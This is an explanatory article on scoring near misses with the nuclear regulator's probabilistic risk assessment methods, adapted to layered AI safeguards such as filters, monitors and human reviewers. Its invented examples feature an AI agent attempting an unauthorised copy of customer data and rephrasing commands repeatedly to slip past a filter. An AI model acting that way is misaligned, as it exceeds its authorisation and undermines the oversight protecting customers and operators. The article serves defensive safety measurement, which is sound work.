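# Scoring near misses of AI safety layers with probabilistic risk assessment

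## What is a near miss, and what does a probabilistic risk model contain?

A near miss is an event in which at least one safety layer failed but the harm under study did not occur. A safety layer is any measure meant to stop or limit harm. For an AI system, it may be a filter, a monitor, a limit on access or a human reviewer. Analysts can score a near miss using probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for nuclear power. The score is the probability that the event would have ended in harm, given what had already failed. Analysts can try the same calculation on AI systems, but its assumptions fit pumps and valves better than they fit learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

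In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent maintain its software. While repairing a failed backup, the agent tries, without authorisation, to copy the customer database to a storage account outside the company. An automated filter checks every outgoing command and lets this one through. Commands that touch customer data must also wait for an engineer to review them, and the engineer on duty notices the destination address and cancels the copy before any data leaves.

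The agent's attempt is the initiating event, the event that first requires the safety layers to work. Each layer then faces a demand, an occasion when it has to work. The filter failed on its demand but the engineer did not, so the company had a near miss. If the engineer had approved the command, the harm would have occurred and the company would have had an accident.

In a different version of the story, a software update switches the filter off on a Monday, someone notices two weeks later, and no agent attempts anything in between. This is a degraded condition without an initiating event. A degraded condition is a period in which a layer was unavailable or weakened, whether or not anything called on it. The length of that period, here two weeks, is the exposure time. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains why such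 periods last. A driver notices a flat tyre right away but doesn't discover a flat spare until it is needed. Filters have the same weakness, since a filter that blocks nothing all week looks the same whether it is broken or had nothing to block.

A precursor is a near miss or degraded condition whose score reaches a set threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, sets that threshold at a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, according to its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). Other fields use the words differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a precursor as any event in the chain that leads to an accident, and a near miss as a chain that was almost complete, which makes it a particularly severe precursor. Under the NRC's definition, many near misses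 score too low to be precursors. That definition suits scoring better because it separates describing an event from judging how serious it was. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) warns that a high reporting threshold lets significant events go unreported, especially unanticipated ones, while a low threshold swamps analysts with false alarms.

"Incident" is the least settled of these terms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so the cancelled copy would qualify. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm and has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Other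 security-critical sectors mostly count harmless events as incidents too. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board requires some malfunctions to be reported even when they harm nobody. For scoring, "incident" works best as a broad term for any event worth recording, whether or not it caused harm.

### What grading by outcome leaves out

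*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides the existing classification schemes for AI incidents into those that sort by why an event occurred and those that sort by what harm it caused. A scheme based on harm would give the invented case a severity of zero, because nobody lost money and no data leaked. It would give the same score to an attempt that the first of six layers blocked and to an afternoon on which the agent attempted nothing.

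That zero leaves out most of what the company learned. The agent attempted an unauthorised transfer, which the company may have thought it would not do. The filter passed a command of the kind it was built to catch. The only remaining safeguard was one engineer's attention, and that engineer might have been on the hundredth command of the shift. An outcome grade is the right way to measure how much harm occurred, but it gives almost no information about what the same event would do next time.

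Industries with rare and severe accidents have learned the importance of near misses from disasters. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that several near misses preceded the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico. Because the well and its blowout preventer had not yet failed catastrophically, the crew hoped they would not do so on its watch. The National Academy of Engineering lists near misses before the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at a Morton Salt plant, and adds that some of the events in those near misses recurred in the accidents. Some regulators now address near misses in their rules. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II framework for banks treats near-miss data as an input to risk management, and that international aviation rules require investigation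 of near misses under a no-blame principle.

Recording near misses is easier than ranking them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) describes a near accident as an event without damage or injury that could have caused harm "under slightly different circumstances". Ranking near misses depends on how different the circumstances would have had to be, which a risk model can quantify.

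### The parts of a risk model

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to break a system into parts and work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The NRC teaches the parts of a risk model with the example of a parachute jump. Leaving the aeroplane is the initiating event, and the main and reserve chutes are the safety layers. If the main chute opens, the jumper floats to the ground; if it fails and the reserve opens, the jumper still floats to the ground; if both fail, the jumper dies. These three outcomes are called end states. In the study of near misses, "end state" usually means only the bad outcome, the harm whose probability the analyst wants to calculate.

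Drawn from left to right, with a fork at each layer into success and failure, the jump becomes an event tree. The tree for the invented case has the same shape:

| Filter | Human review | How the path ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the command | Faces no demand | No data leaves |
| Misses the command | Stops it | No data leaves (the path the company observed) |
| Misses the command | Misses it too | Customer data leaves the company |

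The first two paths end the same way, so they get the same outcome grade. On the tree, the second path is one fork away from the harm.

To use the tree, an analyst needs a failure probability on demand for every fork, which is the chance that the layer fails on a given occasion when it is needed. Sometimes this comes directly from a test record. Otherwise the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure of one layer and works backwards to its causes. NRC's *Top event* describes how each system named across the top of the event tree becomes the starting point of a fault tree. In the NRC's example, the causes of the reserve parachute's failure include a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord, a failed automatic activation device and a dead battery.

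Logic gates connect the causes. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate all of them must occur together. The filter in the invented case fails if someone has switched it off, if the command took a route that bypasses it, or if the filter judged the command harmless, so an OR gate connects these three causes. An AND gate would apply if a crash of the filter's server mattered only when the standby server crashed as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that a finished fault tree shows the smallest combinations of causes that suffice for the failure, called minimal cut sets, and lets the analyst compute the probability of the failure from the probabilities of its causes.

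An analyst extends each branch of a fault tree down to events that have failure data, such as the failure of a pump or a server. When a filter is a learned model, nobody can currently break the event "the filter judged the command harmless" into smaller parts that have failure records. The analyst has to estimate the probability of this misjudgement by testing the whole filter, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test commands resemble the real ones.

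### Conditional probability and independence

The conditional probability of B given A is the chance that B occurs once A is known to have occurred. In symbols:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule that Paté-Cornell calls essential to every computation of the chances of a scenario:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In an invented example, a main parachute fails on one jump in 1,000, and when it does, the reserve fails one time in 100. Before the jump, the chance of death is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. If the main parachute fails and the jumper lands safely under the reserve, we score the near miss by replacing 1/1,000 with 1, because the main did fail, and keeping the 1/100 chance that the reserve would have failed too. The near-miss score is this conditional probability of harm, one in 100, which is a thousand times the chance of death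 before the jump.

For the company, the corresponding score is the chance that the engineer would also have missed the command, given that the agent issued it and the filter passed it. This score depends on the engineer's error rate on commands that the filter wrongly passes, which may well be the ones that look most innocent. The engineer's average error rate over all commands is the wrong number to use, because most commands are routine.

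Two failures are independent if knowing about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged:

P(B given A) = P(B), and therefore P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

An analyst who assumes that layers fail independently can test each one alone and multiply the failure rates. Suppose reserve chutes fail once in 500 openings when tested separately. Under this assumption, the analyst would score a safe landing after a main-chute failure at one in 500. If the reserve actually fails one time in 100 after the main chute fails, perhaps because the same careless person packed both, the score is five times too low. Engineers call the failure of two or more layers from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The more prone AI safety layers are to such failures, the less an analyst can rely on multiplying their failure rates.

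### The layers around an AI system

Developers combine the layers in different ways, but most deployed systems draw on the same six kinds.

| Safety layer | What it does | Is it a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Makes the AI system itself decline harmful requests and actions | Yes; the layer is part of the system it is supposed to restrain |
| Input and output filters | Screen what goes into the system and what comes out, and block what looks harmful | Usually; simple filters use written rules such as lists of forbidden terms |
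| Monitors | Follow the system's activity over time and raise an alarm or halt it | Usually; some monitors only count events or match fixed patterns |
| Access limits and isolation | Withhold passwords, permissions or network connections, or confine the system to a sealed environment | No; ordinary software and configuration do this |
| Human review | Puts a person in a position to approve, reject or stop an action | No, although the reviewer may depend on a learned model's summary or ranking |
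| Defences of outside parties | Stop harm at its target, as with another firm's firewall or a bank's fraud checks | Mixed, and the developer often cannot find out |

Training to refuse can enter an event tree in two ways. If the initiating event is the agent's attempt at an unauthorised action, the training has already failed when the tree begins, and its quality affects only how often such attempts occur. If the tree begins earlier, with the task or request that prompted the attempt, the training is the first fork. An attempt that the filter blocks then counts as a near miss, because one layer has failed. Nuclear analysts face a similar ambiguity. The NRC notes that they use "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down, as the name of both an initiating event and a class of accident sequences. Either starting point is acceptable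 as long as every event in a comparison uses the same one.

The table also shows where the method will be hard to apply. The typical stack relies heavily on learned models to guard another learned model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which argues for applying the method to AI, counts AI systems' inscrutability and their adaptability to new contexts among the main obstacles.

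### Where precursor analysis came from

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. In 1978 a group that the NRC had set up to review the study, usually called the Lewis Committee, recommended making more use of operating data, and in particular applying the study's methods to potentially significant accident sequences and precursors as they occurred. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that summer the NRC founded the Accident Sequence Precursor Program (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) also attributes the program to the special inquiry into the accident, which concluded that both the NRC and the utilities must systematically evaluate operating experience across the industry.

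The first results came out in 1982, after reviewers had gone through about 19,400 event reports and identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. Their models were crude, with one standard set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs, only four initiating events, and little distinction between plants. But the reviewers did have data to work from, and Sattison stresses that the law already required plants to report failures of safety functions and that inspectors stationed at every site could readily detect a failure to report. The OECD's AI monitor, by contrast, relies on news articles, which rarely cover a filter failure that an engineer catches inside a company.

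Sattison thinks the programme's timing was unfortunate, because after Three Mile Island everyone wanted to know how close other plants had come to core damage, and this narrowed the programme from the start. Core damage was one choice of end state, and a near miss can only be scored against a chosen end state. The NRC distinguishes three levels of assessment: Level 1 stops at core damage, Level 2 at the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 at health effects and economic losses beyond the site. The same event gets a different score at each level, because further barriers stand between a damaged core and the public. Three Mile Island was an accident at Level 1 but could almost be called a near miss at Level 3, since the containment building held and later studies found no clear effect on public health.

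Suppose the company's engineer would miss one in ten of the commands that get past the filter. With "customer data leaves the company" as the end state, the near miss scores 0.1. If the end state is "a criminal defrauds a customer", and one in 20 such leaks leads to fraud, the score is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The filter failed in the same way in both cases, and the second score is 20 times lower only because it factors in the chance that something would still prevent fraud after the data had left. Most of what could prevent it is outside the company's control.

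## How does the US nuclear regulator score a near miss?

The Accident Sequence Precursor Program scores events at American power reactors only by their risk of damaging the reactor core. It uses the event reports that companies licensed to run the reactors must send to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When a report looks serious, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened and calculates how likely core damage was.

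Two other NRC programmes use the same plant models. One is a quick assessment that, according to the NRC, its staff make within several days of an event, partly to decide how large an inspection it needs. The other, the Significance Determination Process, is part of the inspection system and measures the risk from a single performance deficiency by the licensee, such as a poorly written maintenance procedure. Precursor analysts have more time, and they count everything abnormal about the plant at the time of the event, including equipment out of service for planned maintenance and failures that were nobody's fault.

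One such failure occurred at the Sequoyah plant, where an emergency diesel generator broke down. These generators supply power when a plant loses its connection to the grid. The NRC concluded that no performance deficiency caused the breakdown, so the inspection system produced no final score. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that the precursor analysts then scored it at 1×10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) for one of the plant's reactors and 5×10⁻⁶ (five in a million) for the other. A risk score should not depend on whether a generator failed through bad luck or neglect, because the core loses the same protection either way.

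### From 165 reports to ten precursors

A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, reads the reports first. It keeps a report if the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong, or if the shutdown came with an event that can lead towards core damage, such as a loss of grid power or reactor coolant. It also keeps reports in which a safety system lost one or more of its trains, the parallel sets of equipment that back each other up. It keeps any other report if the reviewer thinks, from experience, that the event could have led to core damage, or if the licensee calculated a score of at least one in a million.

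In 2024 there were 165 reports, and this screening removed 141 of them. Analysts took up the other 24.

Many events at this stage don't need a detailed analysis. An analyst can make pessimistic assumptions about how long the equipment was out and how completely it had failed, and then do a simple calculation. If even that result falls below the threshold, the event is not a precursor. Sometimes the facts make a calculation unnecessary. At Dresden, staff found air in the pipes of an emergency injection system, but an engineering evaluation showed that the system would still have worked. At Hatch, electronic noise shut off the same type of system for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allow an outage of 14 days, so the analyst rejected the event without a calculation. The reliability of this shortcut depends on the judgement behind the 14-day limit.

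An analyst can also adopt a score from the inspection system. The NRC does not allow this if the reactor tripped (shut down suddenly), if inspectors found no performance deficiency, or if their evaluation omitted other equipment that was out of service at the same time.

Analysts rejected 16 of the 24 reports. The other eight produced nine precursors, because one report, about a diesel generator at Susquehanna, produced a precursor at each of the plant's two reactors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford, where a diesel generator had failed during a 24-hour test. The licensee had issued no event report, so screening reports would never have found it. Eight of the ten precursors were based on inspection findings and two on independent analyses by the precursor programme. Two of the ten results were still preliminary when Hunter published them.

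### Running the plant's risk model

The NRC keeps a standardised risk model of each plant, made of event trees and fault trees. A detailed analysis changes this model to fit the event, in roughly this order:

1. Establish what happened, how the plant's design bears on it, and what state the plant was in throughout.
2. Compare the event with the model, and extend the model where it has no way to represent what happened.
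3. Enter the observed failures and calculate an initial result that gives the crew no credit for restoring anything.
4. Look for ways in which the crew could have restored the lost function by other means or repaired the failed equipment, and add those that were realistic, each with its own chance of failing.
5. Check the accident sequences and combinations of failures behind the result for errors and gaps, and go back to the model if they don't make sense.
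6. Vary the most uncertain assumptions to see how far the result moves, which is called sensitivity analysis.
7. Write down the facts, assumptions and uncertainties, and pass the analysis to independent reviewers.

The separate result in step 3 is useful because it shows how much the final score depends on what the analyst believes the crew would have managed to do. If the step 3 result is one in 100 and the final score is one in 10,000, that belief has lowered the estimated risk by a factor of 100.

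A second analyst and the head of the branch check every evaluation, including those that score below the threshold. Evaluations that score above the threshold also go to the division's managers and then to the licensee, which has 30 days to comment on the assumptions. The NRC publishes the finished analyses, including detailed ones that ended in rejection.

Most of the models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts assess those risks partly by qualitative judgement. Analysts have included earthquakes for all degraded conditions only since 2018, and high winds since 2020. Because they add the risk from every modelled hazard into one number, the same broken pump in an unchanged plant could score higher today than in 2016.

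### Two measures

An event with a reactor trip gets a conditional core damage probability:

Conditional core damage probability = P(core damage given the initiating event and the observed failures)

This is the near-miss score from the parachute example, with core damage in place of the jumper's death.

A degraded condition without a trip needs another measure, because nothing called on the failed equipment. The analyst asks how much more likely core damage was during the exposure time than it would have been with the equipment in its normal state:

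Increase in core damage probability = P(core damage during the exposure time, with the condition) − P(core damage during the same time, without it)

In the hypothetical AI agent case, the two weeks with the filter switched off would call for this second calculation. It subtracts the baseline risk because a reactor with nothing broken still carries some risk over any two weeks, and the score should count only the risk that the broken equipment added.

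For small probabilities the increase is close to a simple product:

Increase ≈ (F₁ − F₀) × T

Here F₁ is the expected number of core-damage accidents per year with the condition, F₀ is the number without it, and T is the exposure time in years. Suppose a plant's expected rate is normally 2 such accidents per 100,000 years of operation, and 8 per 100,000 years when one diesel generator cannot start. If this fault lasted three months, the increase is (8 − 2)/100,000 × 0.25, or 1.5×10⁻⁵.

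If a reactor trips while equipment is degraded, the analyst does both calculations and uses the higher number as the result. A broken pump may matter little in the kind of trip that occurred, but it may have been broken for most of a year, during which a worse event could have made it necessary.

The NRC puts both measures on one scale but accounts for the initiating event differently in each. For the conditional probability, it treats the initiating event as certain because the event occurred. For the increase, it includes the chance that an initiating event would have occurred during the exposure time. The same weekend-long generator failure therefore scores very low if the grid holds and far higher if the grid fails that weekend.

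### Failure memory

It is useless for an analyst to enter everything known about a near miss into the model. The core survived, so the probability of damage given all the facts is zero, the same as the outcome grade.

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook for its risk analysts, uses a rule called the failure memory approach. Analysts enter observed failures as failures, but keep the ordinary failure probability for equipment that worked or wasn't needed.

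Suppose a plant loses its grid connection. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that needs no outside power and fails one time in 20. Core damage follows only if all three fail. For simplicity, the failures are independent and the crew can't repair anything. During the outage, generator A fails and generator B starts.

| What the analyst enters | Generator A | Generator B | Steam-driven pump | Probability of core damage |
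|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loss of the grid | 1/50 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| The failure of A (failure memory) | 1 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The failure of A and the success of B | 1 | 0 | 1/20 | 0 |

The middle row is the score, worked out in the same way as for the parachute jump.

The method treats the failures that occurred as certain but the successes as a matter of chance. This asymmetry makes sense if the purpose is to learn how little protection was left, because B starting that night doesn't show that it always starts. Successes still count, since the plant models use industry-average failure data and each successful start adds one entry to that long record.

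The rule settles a recurring disagreement between the NRC and licensees. After one of several identical components fails, a licensee often tests the others, finds that they work, and argues that the failure was isolated. The NRC requires such tests to show that the plant complies with its operating rules, but does not lower the score when the components pass. Even after one component has failed, the chance that the others share the fault is usually small, so they would probably pass whether or not the risk was higher than normal. The score is supposed to include that small chance, so the analyst marks the broken component as failed, and the NRC's software automatically raises the probability that the others fail too.

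The same reasoning applies to people. If an operator shuts down a leaking pump just before it destroys itself, the analysis has to include the chance that the operator would have arrived after the pump was beyond repair.

### How badly did the equipment fail?

Each branch point in an event tree allows only success or failure, but a pump can be noisy, weak, leaking or not working at all. So the NRC sorts malfunctions into three classes before adding them to the model.

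| Class | State of the equipment | Usual treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Can't work until someone repairs or replaces it | Enter the failure as certain |
| Degraded | Works, but is more likely to fail or may fall short of what the model requires | Raise the failure probability or change the definition of success |
| Incipient | Works without significant loss of performance, but shows signs of a developing fault | Don't count it as a failure |

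Degraded failures take the most judgement. If engineers can estimate how much a crack or worn part raises the chance of failure, the analyst enters the higher probability. If they can't, the analyst may use the probability that the crew would fail to restore the equipment. The analyst may also change what counts as success, for example by requiring two pumps out of three instead of the usual one when one of the three has become weak.

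The analyst classifies equipment by whether it could do the job that the risk model assigns to it, even if the plant's rules require more. A pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute instead of the required 600 breaks the rules, but the analyst records no failure if 500 gallons will keep the core cool. A diesel generator that takes 20 seconds instead of ten to pick up its electrical load is also a reportable failure, but the delay is harmless in most accident sequences.

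Conversely, a pump with a slow oil leak can pass a short test and still count as failed. The models generally require equipment to run for 24 hours, a period called the mission time, so the pump counts as failed if it would run out of oil before then.

When nobody can tell how bad a fault was, analysts tend to assume it was catastrophic. The NRC considers this reasonable if the assumption barely affects the result. Otherwise, the analyst has to state the assumption openly and may include it in the calculation as a source of uncertainty.

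### How long was it broken?

The increase in core damage probability is proportional to the exposure time, which is often unknown for standby equipment. For example, a generator that passes its test in January and fails its test in April could have broken at any time between the two tests.

The NRC has two rules for this. Let t be the time between the last successful operation and the failure or its discovery.

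Full-interval rule: exposure time = t + repair time

Half-interval rule: exposure time = t/2 + repair time

The full interval applies if the fault arose when the equipment last ran, for example because someone set a switch wrongly while shutting it down. Half the interval applies if the fault developed while the equipment stood idle, as corrosion does, and could have disabled it at any point. If the failure was equally likely at every moment, it occurred on average halfway through the interval.

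For the invented generator with t of three months and a negligible repair time, the full-interval rule gives the 1.5×10⁻⁵ calculated above. The half-interval rule gives 7.5×10⁻⁶, which falls in a lower category on the NRC's scale. So the category can depend on what an investigation finds about the cause. The NRC uses the full interval when the cause remains unknown and allows the half interval only after a thorough investigation by experts, so a licensee that wants the lower score has to produce the evidence for it.

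Neither rule fits equipment that wears out only while it runs. In the NRC's example, a component runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down in September after 36 hours of running in total. From April onwards, it had less than 24 hours of running left and could not have completed a real mission, but it passed its tests until September because four hours was too short to reveal the problem. It therefore counts as failed from April, and the exposure time is six months.

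Analysts usually cap the exposure time at one year. A design flaw that dates from the plant's construction 30 years ago gets the same score as if it had appeared 12 months ago, though analysts mention the longer period in the text. The cap makes sense for comparing one year's events with another's, but the score of an old flaw can leave out most of the risk the plant has run. Time when the reactor was shut down normally doesn't count, unless the rules also required the equipment during shutdown.

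An alarming failure can be rated as minor if it is brief. At Watts Bar in May 2024, one train of a cooling system was out for planned maintenance when an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled the other train. The plant lost the whole safety function for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve. Inspectors gave the event their lowest rating. By contrast, all eight degraded conditions among the 2024 precursors lasted at least 92 days. Five of these were failures of diesel generators, which are normally on standby.

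### Thresholds and colours

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the cut-off points, which are the same for both measures, with one exception for initiating events. The inspection system's own four-colour scale corresponds to them as follows.

| Score | Precursor programme | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
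| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ and above | Significant precursor | Red |

The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. Even important precursors are rare. Of the 74 precursors Hunter counts from 2015 to 2024, only two reached 10⁻⁴.

When analysts adopt an inspection result, its colour becomes the official score. Seven of the ten precursors of 2024 appear only as "White Finding", which covers anything from one in a million to almost one in 100,000. The colour is enough to decide what to do about a single event, but adding up the risk from many events requires the underlying numbers.

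The exception concerns the lowest threshold. Reactors trip fairly often without any damage to safety equipment, and the NRC doesn't want to list every routine trip. So for an initiating event, it also calculates two other scores for that plant, one for permanently losing the main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and one for permanently losing the condenser that normally absorbs the heat. If the larger score is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold.

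Under this rule, one 2024 event that was not a precursor scored higher than another that was. A transformer fire at Waterford tripped the reactor and cut part of its outside power. It scored 6×10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so it was not a precursor. A complete loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4×10⁻⁶ and was a precursor. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on which plants had the events, so comparisons between plants should use the scores.

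### Overlapping failures and Davis-Besse

Safety layers back each other up, so two failures at the same time can be far worse than the same two failures a month apart. The NRC calls overlapping outages windowed events. In one of its examples, a pump that removes heat after shutdown and a pump that feeds the steam generators are each out for three months, and the outages overlap for a month and a half. The analyst splits the period into three segments of a month and a half each, with one pump out in the first, both out in the second, and only the other out in the third. The analyst then does a separate calculation for each segment.

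Analysts sometimes discover an overlap only afterwards. For example, a reactor trips and all the equipment needed to respond works. Twenty days later, a backup pump that was not needed during the trip fails a test, and engineers establish that it would not have worked on the day of the trip either. The analyst then scores the trip with the pump counted as failed, although nobody in the control room could have known about the fault at the time.

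To find such cases, analysts search the plant's other event reports, going back a year at most. This search will miss some, because licensees don't usually have to report the failure of a single train in a system that has several. Analysts learn of some unreported failures from inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional risk analysts. The Significance Determination Process generally ignores overlaps between unrelated faults, because it evaluates one deficiency at a time.

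The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why a combined score matters. In February 2002 the plant reported damage to the reactor vessel's head, or lid, and cracks in the nozzles that the control rods pass through to enter the vessel. The NRC scored these together with other problems found on different dates. Debris could have clogged the screens of the emergency sump, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have deteriorated when pumping water from the sump.

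The head is part of the boundary that holds in the reactor's cooling water. If it had given way, water would have poured out and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it, first from a storage tank and then, once the tank ran low, from the sump where the spilled water collects. The cracks and the damaged head made a leak more likely, and the problems with the sump and the pumps made the plant less likely to withstand one.

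The effects of such conditions multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leak normally has a one-in-1,000 chance each year, and pumping from the sump then fails one time in 100. The yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is one in 100,000. If a damaged head makes the leak ten times as likely, and loose debris makes the pumping ten times as likely to fail, that chance rises a hundredfold, to one in 1,000.

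| Condition during the year | Leak | Sump pumping fails | Core damage | Increase over normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Damaged head only | 1/100 | 1/100 | 10 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Debris only | 1/1,000 | 1/10 | 10 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Both | 1/100 | 1/10 | 100 in 100,000 | 99 in 100,000 |

Scoring the two conditions separately and adding the results would give 18 in 100,000, less than a fifth of the true increase. Each condition would score Yellow on its own, but the two score Red when assessed together.

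The real score for Davis-Besse in 2002 was 6×10⁻³, or about one in 170. That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor, and as of July 2024 no later event was on the NRC's list of significant precursors. The same plant had scored 10⁻² in June 1985, when the reactor tripped after losing its main feedwater. An operator then mistakenly cut off the emergency supply too, and the crew had to restore it at the equipment itself. The 2002 score was more than half the 1985 score, even though there was no such emergency in 2002.

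## How would the calculation run for an AI system's safety layers?

Another invented company has an AI agent that can run commands on its servers. Three layers can stop an unauthorised command. A filter reads the command, a monitor reads everything the agent has done in the session and can freeze the session, and a human reviewer has to approve any command that gets past both. In separate tests, whose results are also invented, the filter missed 5% of unauthorised attempts, the monitor 10% and the reviewer 20%. The end state is that the unauthorised action succeeds.

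If the layers fail independently, the chance of harm from one attempt is:

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

Out of 1,000 attempts, the filter stops 950. The monitor stops 45 of the remaining 50. The reviewer rejects four of the last five and approves one.

### Three attempts with the same outcome

Suppose the agent makes three attempts on different days, and each gets further than the last. To score each attempt, the company enters a failure probability of 1 for each layer that failed. It follows the failure memory rule and keeps the ordinary failure probability for each layer that worked or was not called on.

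| What happened | Filter | Monitor | Reviewer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the attempt, and no layer is known to have failed | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| The filter missed it and the monitor stopped it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The filter and the monitor missed it and the reviewer stopped it | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nothing happened to the servers on any of the three days, so an outcome grade would rate the attempts equally, but their scores differ by a factor of up to 200. Of every 1,000 attempts, on average, 50 get past the filter, five of those also get past the monitor, and one of those five succeeds. Once the company knows that an attempt got past both layers, only those five matter in judging how close it came.

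The attempt the filter blocked isn't a near miss, because no layer failed. Its score is still a useful baseline for the other two.

The score does not depend on how reliable the failed layer usually is. If the filter missed half of all attempts instead of 5%, the second attempt in the table would still score 0.02, although the company would see ten times as many like it. The score measures how serious one event was, so the company has to work out separately how often to expect such events.

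Observed failures also make the score less sensitive to bad estimates. Suppose each of the three failure probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The baseline of 0.001 could then be wrong by a factor of 27, because the three errors multiply. The score of 0.02 could be wrong by a factor of nine, and the score of 0.2 only by a factor of three.

A score can change after the event. If the filter blocks an attempt on Tuesday, and an engineer discovers on Friday that the monitor had crashed on Monday, the score for Tuesday's attempt becomes 0.05 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.01. This is ten times the original score, and it makes the attempt a near miss.

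The company also has to decide what counts as one attempt, because an agent whose command fails can rephrase it and try again within seconds. If it makes 20 independent tries, the chance that the filter misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.02. If the filter blocks all 20 tries and the company scores them as one event, that event scores about 0.02, roughly the same as a single attempt that got past the filter. If the company scores them separately, each scores 0.001 and looks routine. It makes more sense to treat a run of tries at the same goal as one initiating event, and the company should adopt that rule before comparing scores.

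### A filter that is off for ten days

Now suppose a configuration error switches the filter off for ten days, and nobody knows of any attempt during that time. This is a degraded condition, so the company needs to calculate how much the chance of harm rose over the exposure time, which depends on how often the agent makes unauthorised attempts. If the rate is 0.05 a day, or one attempt every 20 days, the company should expect half an attempt over the ten days.

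With the filter off, each attempt has a 0.02 chance of succeeding, so the expected number of successful attempts is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. With the filter on, it is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005. If attempts arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of successes:

Filter off: 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995

Filter on: 1 − e^(−0.0005) ≈ 0.0005

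Increase ≈ 0.0095

The result is about half the score of a single attempt that gets past the filter, because the company expected only half an attempt on average over the ten days. If the agent makes an attempt during that time and the monitor stops it, the company scores it as an initiating event with the filter already failed, which gives 0.02. The NRC's practice is to use the higher of the two numbers, so the result becomes 0.02.

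The shortcut for small probabilities, subtracting one expected number of successes from the other, also gives 0.0095. It is inaccurate when attempts are frequent. At five attempts a day, subtraction gives an increase of 0.95, while the exact formula gives 0.58, because several of the expected successes would fall in the same ten days and the formula gives only the probability of at least one.

The attempt rate is a weak point of this calculation. The scores in the first table don't depend on it, but at low rates the score of a degraded condition is nearly proportional to it. The company would take the rate from its own logs, which contain only the attempts that some layer noticed. If the filter writes most of those log entries, switching it off also lowers the recorded rate, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The company should therefore use the rate from a period when the filter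 was working and check whether the agent's tasks have changed since then.

### Which harm, and which threshold?

All the scores so far are for the end state "the unauthorised action succeeds". The company may care more about what happens afterwards. Suppose one successful action in 20 costs a customer money, and one in 100,000 causes more than $1 billion in damage. The three attempts then score as follows.

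| End state | Filter blocked it | Filter missed it | Filter and monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unauthorised action succeeds | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| A customer loses money | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |

The NRC's cut-off points give absurd results in the top row. All three attempts reach 10⁻³, the level of a significant precursor, including the one that the first filter blocked. A company using these cut-offs would have to treat every attempt as an emergency. In the bottom row, only the attempt that got past both the filter and the monitor counts as a precursor, and it barely reaches the cut-off.

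The NRC's lowest threshold is one in a million because core damage is very bad. It ruins a reactor and may endanger the people who live nearby. To carry the threshold over to another harm, someone has to say how bad that harm is compared with core damage. If a regulator cares only about expected harm (probability multiplied by severity), the conversion is:

New threshold = 10⁻⁶ × (severity of core damage ÷ severity of the new harm)

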